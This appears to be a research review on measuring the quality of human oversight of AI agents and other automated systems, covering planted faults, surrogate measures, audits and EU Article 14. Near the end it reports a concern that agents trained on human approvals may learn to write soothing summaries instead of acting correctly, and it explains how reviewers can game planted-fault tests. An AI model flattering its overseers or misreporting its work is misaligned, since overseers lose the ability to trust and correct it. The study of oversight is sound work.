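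Doctors with error-free advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases. If the errors did no damage in the other three cases, accuracy must have fallen by about 29 percentage points in the cases with errors. These figures don't measure how often doctors caught the errors. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so some who diagnosed correctly may never have seen the error.

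A later trial used the same design to test a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors reviewed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with three planted errors. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The overall score doesn't separate catching errors from using good advice, and the lights may have helped simply by pointing to the faulty cases. A reviewer who relies on them could miss a mistake that all the models make.

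Tests with code measure the catch rate directly. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers fixed 39% and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An employer choosing code reviewers might therefore do better to ask about their skill in Python than about how often they delegate to an agent, although the experiment had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

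Known errors can also show when faster review is not more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge whether an agent's answers were correct. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer with the new display than with the old one.

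Waiting for natural errors yields much less evidence. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-drafted hospital notes that found one fabrication, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from the draft removed it. That is encouraging, but with one error and six readers, the true removal rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

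### Rare faults and vigilance

Planting faults makes faults more common, and people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises a laboratory search task in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites evidence that this prevalence effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport officers.

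One explanation is that people change their response threshold. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, hits and false alarms both fall, and people decide sooner that nothing is there. This is partly reasonable, since demanding more evidence for rare events helps minimise total errors, but it is a bad policy when a miss can destroy an aeroplane. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues instead that people mentally disengage more often when there is little to find.

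Either way, the test can overstate how well the overseer normally performs. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, 2.9% of bags contained a projected threat. If a company with one natural fault per 1,000 cases planted faults at that rate for a week, faults would be about 30 times as common as usual, and the test might measure vigilance that faded once the planting stopped. The medical trials are even further from ordinary practice, because half their cases contained errors.

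Planting faults all the time avoids most of this problem, because the overseer always works under test conditions, and it may even improve detection. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

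In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the extra targets among the ordinary images, as TIP does. In their first experiment, students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, and telling the students afterwards that the T had been there, helped them find more of the Ts in the original 250. False alarms didn't increase detectably, though they were so rare that a small rise would have been hard to see.

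When students looked for both Ts and Os but the researchers planted only Ts, the students got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students' eyes went first to shapes resembling the letter the researchers planted most often, though they did not look at more of the display. This may explain why the benefit did not extend to other targets.

The evidence from professional tasks is less favourable. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into a breast-screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Telling people about a fault may also keep them alert only briefly. The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks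 differed, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Unrealistic faults and blind spots

A planted fault can be too easy to catch because it looks fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of threat image projection (TIP) images, and about a third looked unrealistic. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, an overall hit rate of 90% would mean they caught only 85% of the realistic ones, since ⅓ + ⅔ × 0.85 = 0.90. An overall hit rate of 80% would mean they caught only 70% of them.

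Airports can reduce this problem by X-raying whole bags with real prohibited items inside and discarding any image that looks wrong. With this method, they can also insert bags known to be harmless to count false alarms. The ordinary TIP system at the European airport could not count false alarms because it recorded only how many other bags screeners rejected, often for good reasons such as oversized liquids.

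With AI output, evaluators can reuse mistakes that a system has made, or choose tasks that it often gets wrong. In an early study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people used an agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result without anyone planting an error.

The way an error is presented can affect whether reviewers catch it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that 46 doctors resisted 92% of incorrect AI advice when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% when it did. The doctors judged whether a source supported the answer, so the citation may not have caused the whole difference. Even so, an evaluator who plants errors without plausible sources will probably overestimate how many real errors reviewers catch.

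A more basic objection is that these tests cover too little of the job. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most experiments on AI oversight use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, which leaves a gap between research and what overseers do at work. Planting faults in people's normal workflow partly addresses this, but the evaluators still have to think of the faults first. Catching every planted double refund is no evidence that a reviewer would notice a new kind of fraud. Covert testers can try things the routine test's designers did not foresee, and at airports they also test hand searches and pat-downs, which TIP leaves out.

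Trust is harder to repair. Staff who discover secret tests by accident may see them as a trap and focus on spotting them. Announcing the programme in advance should help, and it need not ruin the measurement, since the European screeners knew that TIP was monitoring them. Screeners may also mistake a real gun for a test, because nearly every threat they see is fictional. TIP addresses this by identifying its own images immediately. But Buser and colleagues warn that people who encounter threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe as soon as the machine reports that it added no image.

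The planted-fault score can also become a target. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their TIP results, and screeners can raise their hit rate by rejecting more bags or by memorising the images. Memorising is feasible. The European airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images, each showing some 250 objects from four angles, and replaced as little as 10% of the images a year. The average screener saw 345 images every six months, enough to see each object more than once a year.

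Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise in TIP scores came from better screening rather than familiar pictures. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. Comparing the trend with results from covert tests of similar difficulty would also help, because memorising a picture of a gun doesn't make screeners better at finding a real one that the library has never shown.

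## Statistical tests of whether a proxy tracks oversight quality

Medical researchers have spent decades working out when a convenient measure, which they call a surrogate endpoint, can stand in for the one that matters. A trial of a heart drug may take years to count enough deaths, but a portable recorder can quickly show whether the drug has steadied the heartbeat.

By the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors who had many extra heartbeats of a certain kind were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress those beats, so it seemed reasonable to hope the drugs would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. For each patient, the investigators first looked for a drug that suppressed the extra beats. If they found one, they randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.

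According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died over an average follow-up of ten months (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped giving both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats that predicted death, but they more than doubled the death rate.

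### Prentice's criterion

Four months before those results appeared, the biostatistician Ross Prentice had proposed a strict standard for surrogates in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, the central requirement is:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once you know a patient's surrogate result, knowing their treatment should not help you predict their outcome any better. The heart drugs almost certainly failed this test. Suppressing the beats should have gone with fewer deaths, so the drugs must have been killing people in a way that the count of beats did not reflect. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) explains that the surrogate must also predict the outcome. Otherwise, an irrelevant number could pass the test whenever the treatment had no effect.

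For oversight, Z might be a new interface or a bonus, S the review time, and T whether the reviewer catches a fault. Suppose reviewers who spend two minutes on a faulty claim catch the fault 80% of the time. Their company then pays a randomly chosen group of them a bonus for two-minute reviews. If reviewers on the bonus who spend two minutes catch only 60% of faults, the proxy has failed, because a manager who sees a two-minute review in the log must also know whether the reviewer was on the bonus to estimate the chance that they caught the fault.

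Showing that a proxy fails this criterion is much easier than showing that it passes, because a small experiment may find no difference for lack of data. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) write in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* that Prentice's criteria remain important as concepts but have not led to convincing claims that any surrogate is valid.

### Quicker drivers, worse takeovers

In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds to take over responded faster than drivers given seven, but took over less carefully. That result compares group averages. In the invented example below, quicker drivers are safer within each group, but the group that is quicker on average is less safe. Each group has 100 drivers, split evenly into a quicker and a slower half.

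| Time budget | Quicker half | Slower half | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1.8 s, 80% safe | 2.8 s, 60% safe | 2.3 s, 70% safe |
| 7 s | 2.8 s, 95% safe | 3.8 s, 85% safe | 3.3 s, 90% safe |

Cutting the time budget from seven seconds to five makes every driver one second quicker, but the share of safe takeovers falls from 90% to 70%. A researcher who had studied only the seven-second group might have predicted a rise to 100%, because drivers in that group who were one second quicker had 10 percentage points more safe takeovers.

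The prediction fails because drivers with the same takeover time were not equally likely to be safe under the two time budgets. Of those who took 2.8 seconds, 95% were safe with the longer budget but only 60% with the shorter one.

Buyse and colleagues describe three ways in which this kind of mismatch arises in medicine, and all three have counterparts in oversight:

- The intervention can affect the outcome directly. A shorter budget leaves less room to manoeuvre, however quickly the driver responds.
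- Something else can cause both good scores and good outcomes. Alert drivers are both quick and safe, but hurrying a driver doesn't make them alert.
- People can act on the proxy. If a manager assigns a second checker to slow reviewers, a design that slows everyone down will also bring in more second checkers, who may catch the faults that the slower reviewers miss.

In the extreme case, which statisticians call the "surrogate paradox", a treatment improves the surrogate and better surrogate values go with better outcomes, yet the treatment does harm. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, warns that this can happen even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule it out. Better surrogate values must go with better outcomes in each group, the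 treatment must improve the surrogate across its whole range, and people with the same surrogate value must do at least as well with the treatment as without it. The driving example meets the first two conditions but fails the third. Checking the third requires outcome data, which researchers who rely on a proxy usually lack.

The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues contains a milder reversal in real data. Across tasks with a silent defect, participants' eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed the defect than when they missed it (147 against 167). But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another, the rate was about seven per minute higher on the task where they succeeded. This second result became uncertain after the researchers adjusted for task length and other differences. Even so, a company that used the first result to set a target for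 a low rate could push each programmer in the wrong direction.

### Correlations between people and between designs

A proxy that separates good overseers from bad ones may therefore be useless for choosing between two interfaces. To justify using it for that choice, researchers need many experiments, each comparing two designs. They measure how much each new design changed the proxy and the criterion, then check whether larger improvements in one go with larger improvements in the other.

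Cancer researchers have run this kind of test. Some people with breast cancer have drug treatment before surgery, and pathologists then check whether any tumour remains. Buyse and colleagues cite an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, in which those with no tumour left had a 56% lower rate of relapse and similar events than the rest. Tumour clearance is therefore a very good sign for an individual patient. But the treatments' effects on tumour clearance explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on those later events (R² = 0.03, 95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25). Critics fairly object that there were only 12 trials and that the treatments differed a lot, but the correlation between patients is still not evidence about the treatments' effects.

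Other surrogates do pass. In eight trials of drugs for another group of breast-cancer patients, effects on survival without relapse explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival. Using that surrogate could roughly halve the wait for a trial's results.

Outright reversals may also be uncommon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that a change to a website seldom has opposite effects in the short and long run. Across 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This is only partly reassuring for oversight, because the platforms' best proxy is often an early measurement of the same metric they care about later, whereas takeover time isn't an early measurement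 of safety.

Chance differences between groups can make effects on a proxy and a criterion correlate across experiments, even when the designs being tested do nothing. For example, if one group happens to include more alert reviewers, both its review times and its catches may look better. Sigerson and colleagues illustrate this with placebo experiments, in which analysts randomly reshuffle who was in which group. No real effects exist, yet the apparent effects on two measures correlate strongly. One remedy is to split each experiment's participants at random, then measure the change in the proxy in one half and the change in the criterion in the other.

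### Changing the proxy alone

Few organisations that employ overseers have a dozen such experiments to compare, but they can run simpler tests. One is to change only the proxy. An insurer could lock the "approve" button for an extra minute on randomly chosen claims and compare how many planted faults reviewers catch with and without the delay. If reviews take a minute longer but reviewers catch no more faults, a manager who treats long reviews as careful ones is substituting the proxy for oversight quality.

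Whether raising a proxy improves the outcome depends on how people raise it. The seven-minute colonoscopy policy lengthened examinations without a clear gain in polyps found, whereas the randomised trial of nine-minute withdrawals found that they detected more adenomas. A lock on a button can also remind people to be careful, so the insurer might credit the extra minute with an improvement caused by the reminder.

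A more common mistake is to plant too few faults. The insurer needs about 350 planted faults in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 70%. With 50 in each, it would miss that improvement about four times in five and might wrongly conclude that review time is irrelevant.

### Making oversight worse on purpose

Researchers can also make oversight worse on purpose, in a simulator or with planted faults that can do no harm, by distracting the overseers or hiding information they need. If the hit rate falls but the proxy doesn't get worse, the proxy can't detect that kind of bad oversight. Hands-on time has this weakness. Zeeb and colleagues found that drivers who had been reading got their hands back on the wheel as quickly as the others but then steered less steadily.

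In an example from outside oversight, Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse. Users put more effort into refining their queries to finish the same task, then gradually came back less often. A metric that counted early activity as satisfaction would have shown an improvement.

*Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI, pairs this test with a check that harmless changes do not affect the score. Moving the "approve" button to the far side of the screen might add half a second to every response without affecting anyone's judgement. If the move changes a team's score, the score partly measures screen layout.

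This test can easily be too lenient. Almost any proxy will detect a driver who has fallen asleep, but that doesn't show it can detect one who is thinking about work. People may also compensate for a distraction by trying harder, so researchers have to confirm that the hit rate fell before they conclude that an unchanged proxy has failed.

### Rewarding the proxy in some teams

A company that plans to pay reviewers for fast responses could first pay only half its teams, chosen at random, and just record response times in the rest. It would plant the same faults in both groups' work. One warning sign is that the rewarded teams get faster but catch no more faults, or catch fewer. Another is that rewarded reviewers catch fewer faults than unrewarded reviewers with the same response time, which violates Prentice's criterion with the reward as Z.

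UK ambulance services offer a similar comparison, but without random assignment. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compared how the UK's four countries handled a common target of reaching 75% of potentially life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Only England made the target part of a public star rating, under which the heads of failing services risked losing their jobs. England met the target, and the other three countries missed it by wide margins.

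Pressure clearly changed the recorded times. But Bevan and Hamblin also examined evidence of gaming in England, and both faster ambulances and records that only made them look faster would improve the score. Distinguishing between the two requires a measure such as survival rates. The four countries could also have differed in other ways, which is why a company should choose its teams at random.

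Even a randomised version of this test can wrongly suggest that a proxy is safe to reward. Reviewers may need months to learn how to game a bonus, so a four-week trial could end before the gaming starts. If teams talk to each other, the unrewarded ones may copy the shortcuts, which would make the two groups look alike. The trial also needs enough teams, not just enough reviewers, because one good or bad team leader can affect everybody in a team.

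### Repeating the comparison over time

A proxy that passes all these tests can still go out of date. Buyse and colleagues report that in advanced bowel cancer, treatment effects on the time before the disease progressed once explained 98% of the variation in treatment effects on survival. In a later analysis with more trials, the figure was 46%. They suggest that a surrogate can weaken in this way when effective treatments after progression become more widely used.

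Sigerson and colleagues describe a faster way for a proxy to stop tracking its outcome. Suppose a platform finds that people who return on day seven tend to still be there on day 60. If it then sends everyone a notification every seven days, more people will return on day seven, but their return will no longer predict whether they stay until day 60 as it did before.

An organisation can check whether a proxy still tracks oversight quality by planting new faults every few months and comparing hit rates at the same value of the proxy. If reviewers who spend two minutes on a case caught 80% of faults last year and catch 65% of equally hard ones now, the same review time no longer indicates the same quality of oversight. The faults have to be equally hard because a change in difficulty could also explain a change in the hit rate.

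Watching only the correlation can raise a false alarm. If a target pushes everyone towards similar review times, the correlation can fall simply because review times vary less. Suppose the correlation between review time and faults caught is 0.6, and a target halves the spread of review times. The correlation falls to about 0.35 even if each extra minute helps as much as before.

Many organisations will check a proxy once and then record only the proxy. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) deals with the medical version, in which one study measures both the surrogate and the outcome and the next measures only the surrogate. It assesses the risk of a wrong conclusion if the relation between surrogate and outcome differs somewhat in the second study. A proxy's failure in one setting doesn't always apply in another either. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that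 doctors have often applied the heart trial's result to patients quite unlike those it studied.

### Bunching at the threshold

The simplest test uses only the log of response times. Suppose a security team must acknowledge every alert within 60 seconds. Without that target, about as many responses should take 56–60 seconds as 61–65. If the log contains 400 responses of 56–60 seconds and only 40 of 61–65, analysts are responding to the limit or somebody is adjusting the records.

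But bunching can also appear when a target leaves people better off. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) used bunching to study an English policy that pressed emergency departments to treat patients within four hours. The policy cut affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes. It also distorted medical decisions, with doctors admitting more patients and treating them more intensively. Yet deaths fell by 14%, which the researchers attribute to the shorter waits.

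Bunching can also have innocent explanations, such as software that sends a reminder at 55 seconds or staff who write down times in round numbers. A smooth log doesn't rule out gaming, because analysts who dismiss every alert after five seconds will produce no bunching at 60 seconds.

### When no criterion is certain

All these tests except bunching need a criterion. Real failures are too rare to provide one quickly, and planted faults are an imperfect substitute.

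An unreliable criterion also makes a good proxy look bad. Random error in either measure shrinks the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of proxy × reliability of criterion)

If the proxy's reliability is 0.9 and the planted-fault score's is 0.5, they would correlate at only 0.67 even if they measured exactly the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.45 would then imply a true correlation of about 0.67.

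Psychologists rarely have a certain criterion to test a measure against, so they look for a pattern across several imperfect measures. They use this pattern to assess construct validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines as whether an instrument captures the phenomenon it is supposed to measure. Evidence of validity is convergent if the instrument correlates with related measures and discriminant if it does not correlate with unrelated ones.

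Suppose the insurer is choosing between two proxies and finds these correlations among its reviewers (again, the numbers are invented).

| | Pages of the file opened | Speed of review |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults caught | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Senior colleague's rating, without seeing the log | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Typing speed | 0.05 | 0.55 |

The criteria in the first two rows are both imperfect, but they have different weaknesses, and both support the number of pages opened as the better proxy. Speed of review mostly reflects how fast people type. The pattern would be less convincing if the senior colleague had seen the planted-fault scores, or if both measures covered only familiar kinds of fault, because their agreement could then come from a shared error.

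The programming experiment allows a similar comparison against a real criterion, whether participants fixed the silent defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. On tasks where they fixed it, they also went without typing for a larger share of the time (62% compared with 43%), which fits with stopping to read and think. Heart and breathing measures did not reliably distinguish the two outcomes.

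When participants rated their checking as more thorough than usual, they tended to have spent longer on it and were more likely to have caught the defect. But participants who generally gave themselves high ratings had not spent more time or run the code more often than those who gave themselves low ones. A programmer could therefore use the rating to decide which piece of work to look at again, but a manager would learn very little from it about which programmers check carefully.

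## Safeguards in incentives, audits and regulation

An organisation that finds its proxy has drifted from oversight quality will often keep using it, because it has no other measure to record every day. It can still change how much depends on the proxy and how soon someone notices such drift.

### Minimum standards, paired measures and pay

One option is to set a minimum instead of rewarding ever-higher scores. An insurer might reject any refusal that a doctor signed in under 30 seconds, and give no credit for time beyond that. This would rule out the 1.2-second signature without encouraging doctors to prolong reviews for show. Manheim recommends such limits because many measures fail when people optimise them too hard.

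People tend to treat a limit as a target. Manheim gives the example of limits on airline crews' working hours. Once airlines had to log those hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, and he thinks crews may now be more overworked than before. A hurried doctor given a 30-second minimum could likewise conclude that 31 seconds is enough.

Rewarding speed alone also gives correct judgement no weight. Recording correctness as well as speed fixes this, provided the organisation doesn't average the two. A reviewer who scores 100 for speed and 60 for correctness has the same average as one who scores 70 and 90, so fast clicks can make up for missed faults. It is safer to require an acceptable correctness score before considering speed.

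Correctness takes much more work to measure than speed. Using the two measures together also gives little protection if people can game both in the same way. Reviewers who have learned to recognise planted faults can slow down for those, rush through everything else, and look both fast and accurate.

Some measures are useful for identifying problems but cause harm once pay or rankings depend on them. Manheim describes a UK reading check that researchers developed to identify young schoolchildren at risk of falling behind, but that soon became a way to grade teachers and schools. He would rather use performance measures to find people who are doing well and have them mentor those who are struggling. The right response to a reviewer's falling review times might be to give the reviewer a break.

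An employer that promises not to tie pay to a measure gives up a way to motivate staff, and the promise works only if staff believe it. The employer also can't ignore a reviewer who catches nothing, but it can suspend that person's authority to approve risky actions without cutting their pay. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that employers reward high-quality oversight and drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Rewarding oversight is the difficult part because it requires a measure, and the paper acknowledges that measures of reviewers' behaviour are subject to Goodhart's law.

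### Audits, retests and retirement rules

In a random deep audit, experts re-examine a random sample of past decisions with the full record and plenty of time. This can uncover faults that a reviewer approved and nobody complained about. The sample has to be random because complaints reveal only mistakes that somebody noticed.

CNA's *Goodhart's Law* (2022), guidance for analysts from a US research organisation, recommends using data that the organisation being measured did not generate, and taking fresh measurements rather than relying on existing data that someone may have compromised. A review team's written reasons for its own approvals meet neither criterion. Audits take a lot of expert time, though, and auditors also miss faults. They may tend to agree with a verdict they can see, so it is better to hide it.

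A proxy needs a new check when the system, workload or staff changes. For example, if an update removes an agent's crude errors and leaves only subtle ones, a review time that used to be long enough may now be too short. Manheim suggests setting a date to re-evaluate each measure and listing events that should trigger an earlier re-evaluation. The fixed date matters because slow drift has no obvious trigger. Retesting after every change may be impractical, since some AI products change faster than anyone can collect enough planted faults for a test. A company could save the full retest for a new model or new permissions and run a smaller one after minor updates.

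It also helps to write down in advance what result would lead the organisation to drop the measure. Otherwise, a manager who likes the measure can explain away any bad result. Langer and colleagues see a similar danger in legal audits, where a company could defend almost any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible. Even with a rule set in advance, an organisation may drop a useful measure because of an unlucky sample. Manheim accepts that organisations should sometimes stop measuring altogether, if the measure distorts behaviour more than it helps.

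### A measurement plan for people who approve an agent's actions

In a hypothetical example, a company uses an AI agent to maintain its customers' databases. Twelve reviewers approve or reject about 50,000 of its actions a month, which is roughly 200 per reviewer per working day.

For every action, the software logs the agent's version, the queue length, the reviewer's hours on shift, the files the reviewer opened, the review time and the verdict. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several warning signs to look for in such a log. Review time may drop while the approval rate stays the same, or fail to rise as the agent's work gets more complex. Reviewers may also stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The company uses these signs only to decide where to look more closely.

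The company also takes two samples:

- Planted faults make up 0.5% of the requests. That is about 62 per reviewer each quarter, enough for a rough estimate of each person's hit rate.
- Senior engineers from another department audit 1,000 random approvals and 200 random rejections a month, without seeing the verdicts. At ten minutes each, this takes 200 hours, or about a tenth of the reviewers' own working time.

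The hit rate on planted faults must agree with the hit rate on real faults, which the company estimates from the audit. One quarter's results, excluding the planted faults, might look like this.

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in the quarter | 147,000 | 3,000 |
| Actions audited | 3,000 | 600 |
| Faults found by the audit | 6 (0.2%) | 240 (40%) |
| Estimated faults among all actions | 294 | 1,200 |

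Reviewers therefore caught about 1,200 of 1,494 real faults, or 80%. This estimate depends on only six missed faults, so the true figure could be from about 65% to 92%. If reviewers caught 85% of the planted faults, the two measures agree. A single month's audit would have given a range of about 53% to 97%, too wide to be a useful check on the planted-fault result.

Suppose instead that reviewers catch 85% of planted faults but only 50% of real ones. The planted faults are probably too easy, or reviewers have learned to recognise them. The company stops relying on the planted-fault score and bases new planted faults on the real ones found in the audit. It also requires a second reviewer for the kinds of action where reviewers missed real faults, until the two catch rates agree again.

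If reviewers catch 50% of planted faults and 85% of real ones, the planted faults may be unusually hard to catch. The auditors may also be missing the same real faults as the reviewers, which would make the reviewers look better than they are. The company can test the auditors by planting faults in their sample. If both of the reviewers' rates are near 50%, both measures indicate poor oversight, and the company restricts what the agent can do until the rates improve.

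The company doesn't rank its reviewers. Even if all twelve would catch 80% of faults in the long run, the best and worst scores in a quarter would typically differ by about 17 percentage points through luck alone.

The plan also says when to stop reporting review time. Every six months, the company sorts the planted faults by how quickly the reviewer had been working earlier that day. It can't use the time spent on the planted fault itself, because catching a fault and writing the rejection takes longer. If reviewers catch no more faults when working slowly than when working fast, the company stops reporting review time. With about 500 planted faults in the slowest third and 500 in the fastest, the comparison has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap of eight percentage points in the catch rate, but it could easily miss a smaller one. The company also repeats the comparison after a new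 version of the agent, a much longer queue or a large change of staff.

### What Article 14 requires

EU law is less specific. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider either builds them into the system or specifies them for the organisation that deploys it.

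As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop the system safely with a button or a similar procedure

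The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Union or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. Two people who each catch 80% of false matches would together catch 96% if their errors were independent, but a blurry photograph could lead both to make the same mistake.

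Article 14 requires that the system make effective oversight possible, but it does not specify how to show that the overseers are effective. It sets no minimum hit rate and no number of test cases.

Companies have more time to work this out than they expected. The Council of the EU approved amendments delaying the high-risk rules on 29 June 2026, according to its *Timeline*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the same dates for the human oversight requirement. The Commission's version, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, marks no change to the article's wording.

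Standards are supposed to make the requirement testable. In 2025, Langer and colleagues named two still in development: a Trustworthiness Framework from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and an international draft, ISO/IEC CD 42105. They expected compliance testing to fall between simple checklists and experiments with overseers, but setting a clear standard for "effective" oversight remained a challenge. They warned that without concrete standards, virtually any implementation could count as compliant. They also thought the uncertainty could discourage small businesses from using AI, because few can afford a compliance department.

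### Checklists, experiments and the Dagstuhl template

Langer and colleagues compare the two approaches.

| | Checklist | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor does | Confirms, for example, that overseers had training and that a stop button exists | Has overseers monitor the system for a set time and records whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly |
| Main strength | Quick, and similar to existing product audits | Provides evidence that oversight works, and can compare designs |
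| Main cost | Can't cover everything, and may approve oversight that doesn't work | Needs specialists and time, and results may not apply elsewhere |

A checklist is most informative when an item is missing. A system that nobody can stop fails the requirement for human oversight, however attentive its overseers are. A completed checklist is much weaker evidence that a system meets the requirement.

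Empirical tests aren't conclusive either. Langer and colleagues point out that reliable conclusions about a design, such as a way of explaining the AI's outputs, often require several studies. They suggest that regulators may eventually need meta-analyses, which would mean that each company doesn't have to repeat the same experiments.

They propose combining the approaches by adding an empirical test when the checklist result isn't clear enough. This would save money, but it could easily miss the worst cases. A company with perfect paperwork and an overseer who catches nothing would get a very clear result, so nobody would test it. Regulators could instead run empirical tests on a small random sample of the companies that pass.

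Gaube and colleagues developed a more detailed template for describing oversight after a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. An organisation using the template first documents the task, the AI system, its users and their organisational setting. It then records who oversees the system, with what tools and authority, and how they monitor it, assess risks, decide and intervene. The template covers three layers of oversight: correcting individual outputs, changing the system after problems emerge over time, and enforcing legal or contractual duties.

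For evaluation, organisations using the template name measurable results of oversight, such as lower error rates. The framework also lists five preconditions that could help explain a failed test. Overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also have the ability and authority to act, and a feasible intervention. For example, if reviewers miss planted faults because the screen hides a file name, more training won't help much.

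Gaube and colleagues applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave responsibility to the other, which is also a risk with Article 14's two-person rule. These exercises show that the template can help find flaws on paper, but not that organisations using it prevent more harm. Gaube and colleagues list how to evaluate the effectiveness of oversight as an open question.

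### Replacing reviewers or supporting them

Tests can also show that human review is failing, and people disagree about how to respond. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, people blocked 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and an automated check blocked 89%, so the company made the check the default for routine approvals on several plans.

Mitchell and colleagues would redesign the work around the overseer. They argue that current agents overwhelm people with material they can't follow and ask for approval again and again, which wears down attention. They also draw on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to step in when it fails. By this argument, a low hit rate is a reason to change the job. They propose, among other things, that:

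- reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation
- the software groups related actions so that people can judge them together
- reviewers take enforced breaks and regularly do the underlying work without AI
- nobody reviews output whose approval would benefit them

Mitchell and colleagues also worry that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to write soothing summaries instead of acting correctly. They present this as a possibility, supported by related findings about chatbots that flatter their users. To prevent it, they would check approvals against independent measures of oversight quality before using them in training.

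The two sides agree on more than it seems. Mitchell and colleagues' own list includes automated checks for anything that doesn't need judgement and limits on what an agent may do alone, so that people see only the decisions that need them. The two sides disagree mainly about which decisions those are, and whether people will handle them any better once the routine prompts are gone.

Having people review an agent's plans instead of its individual commands, and leaving the commands to software, could replace one proxy with another. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

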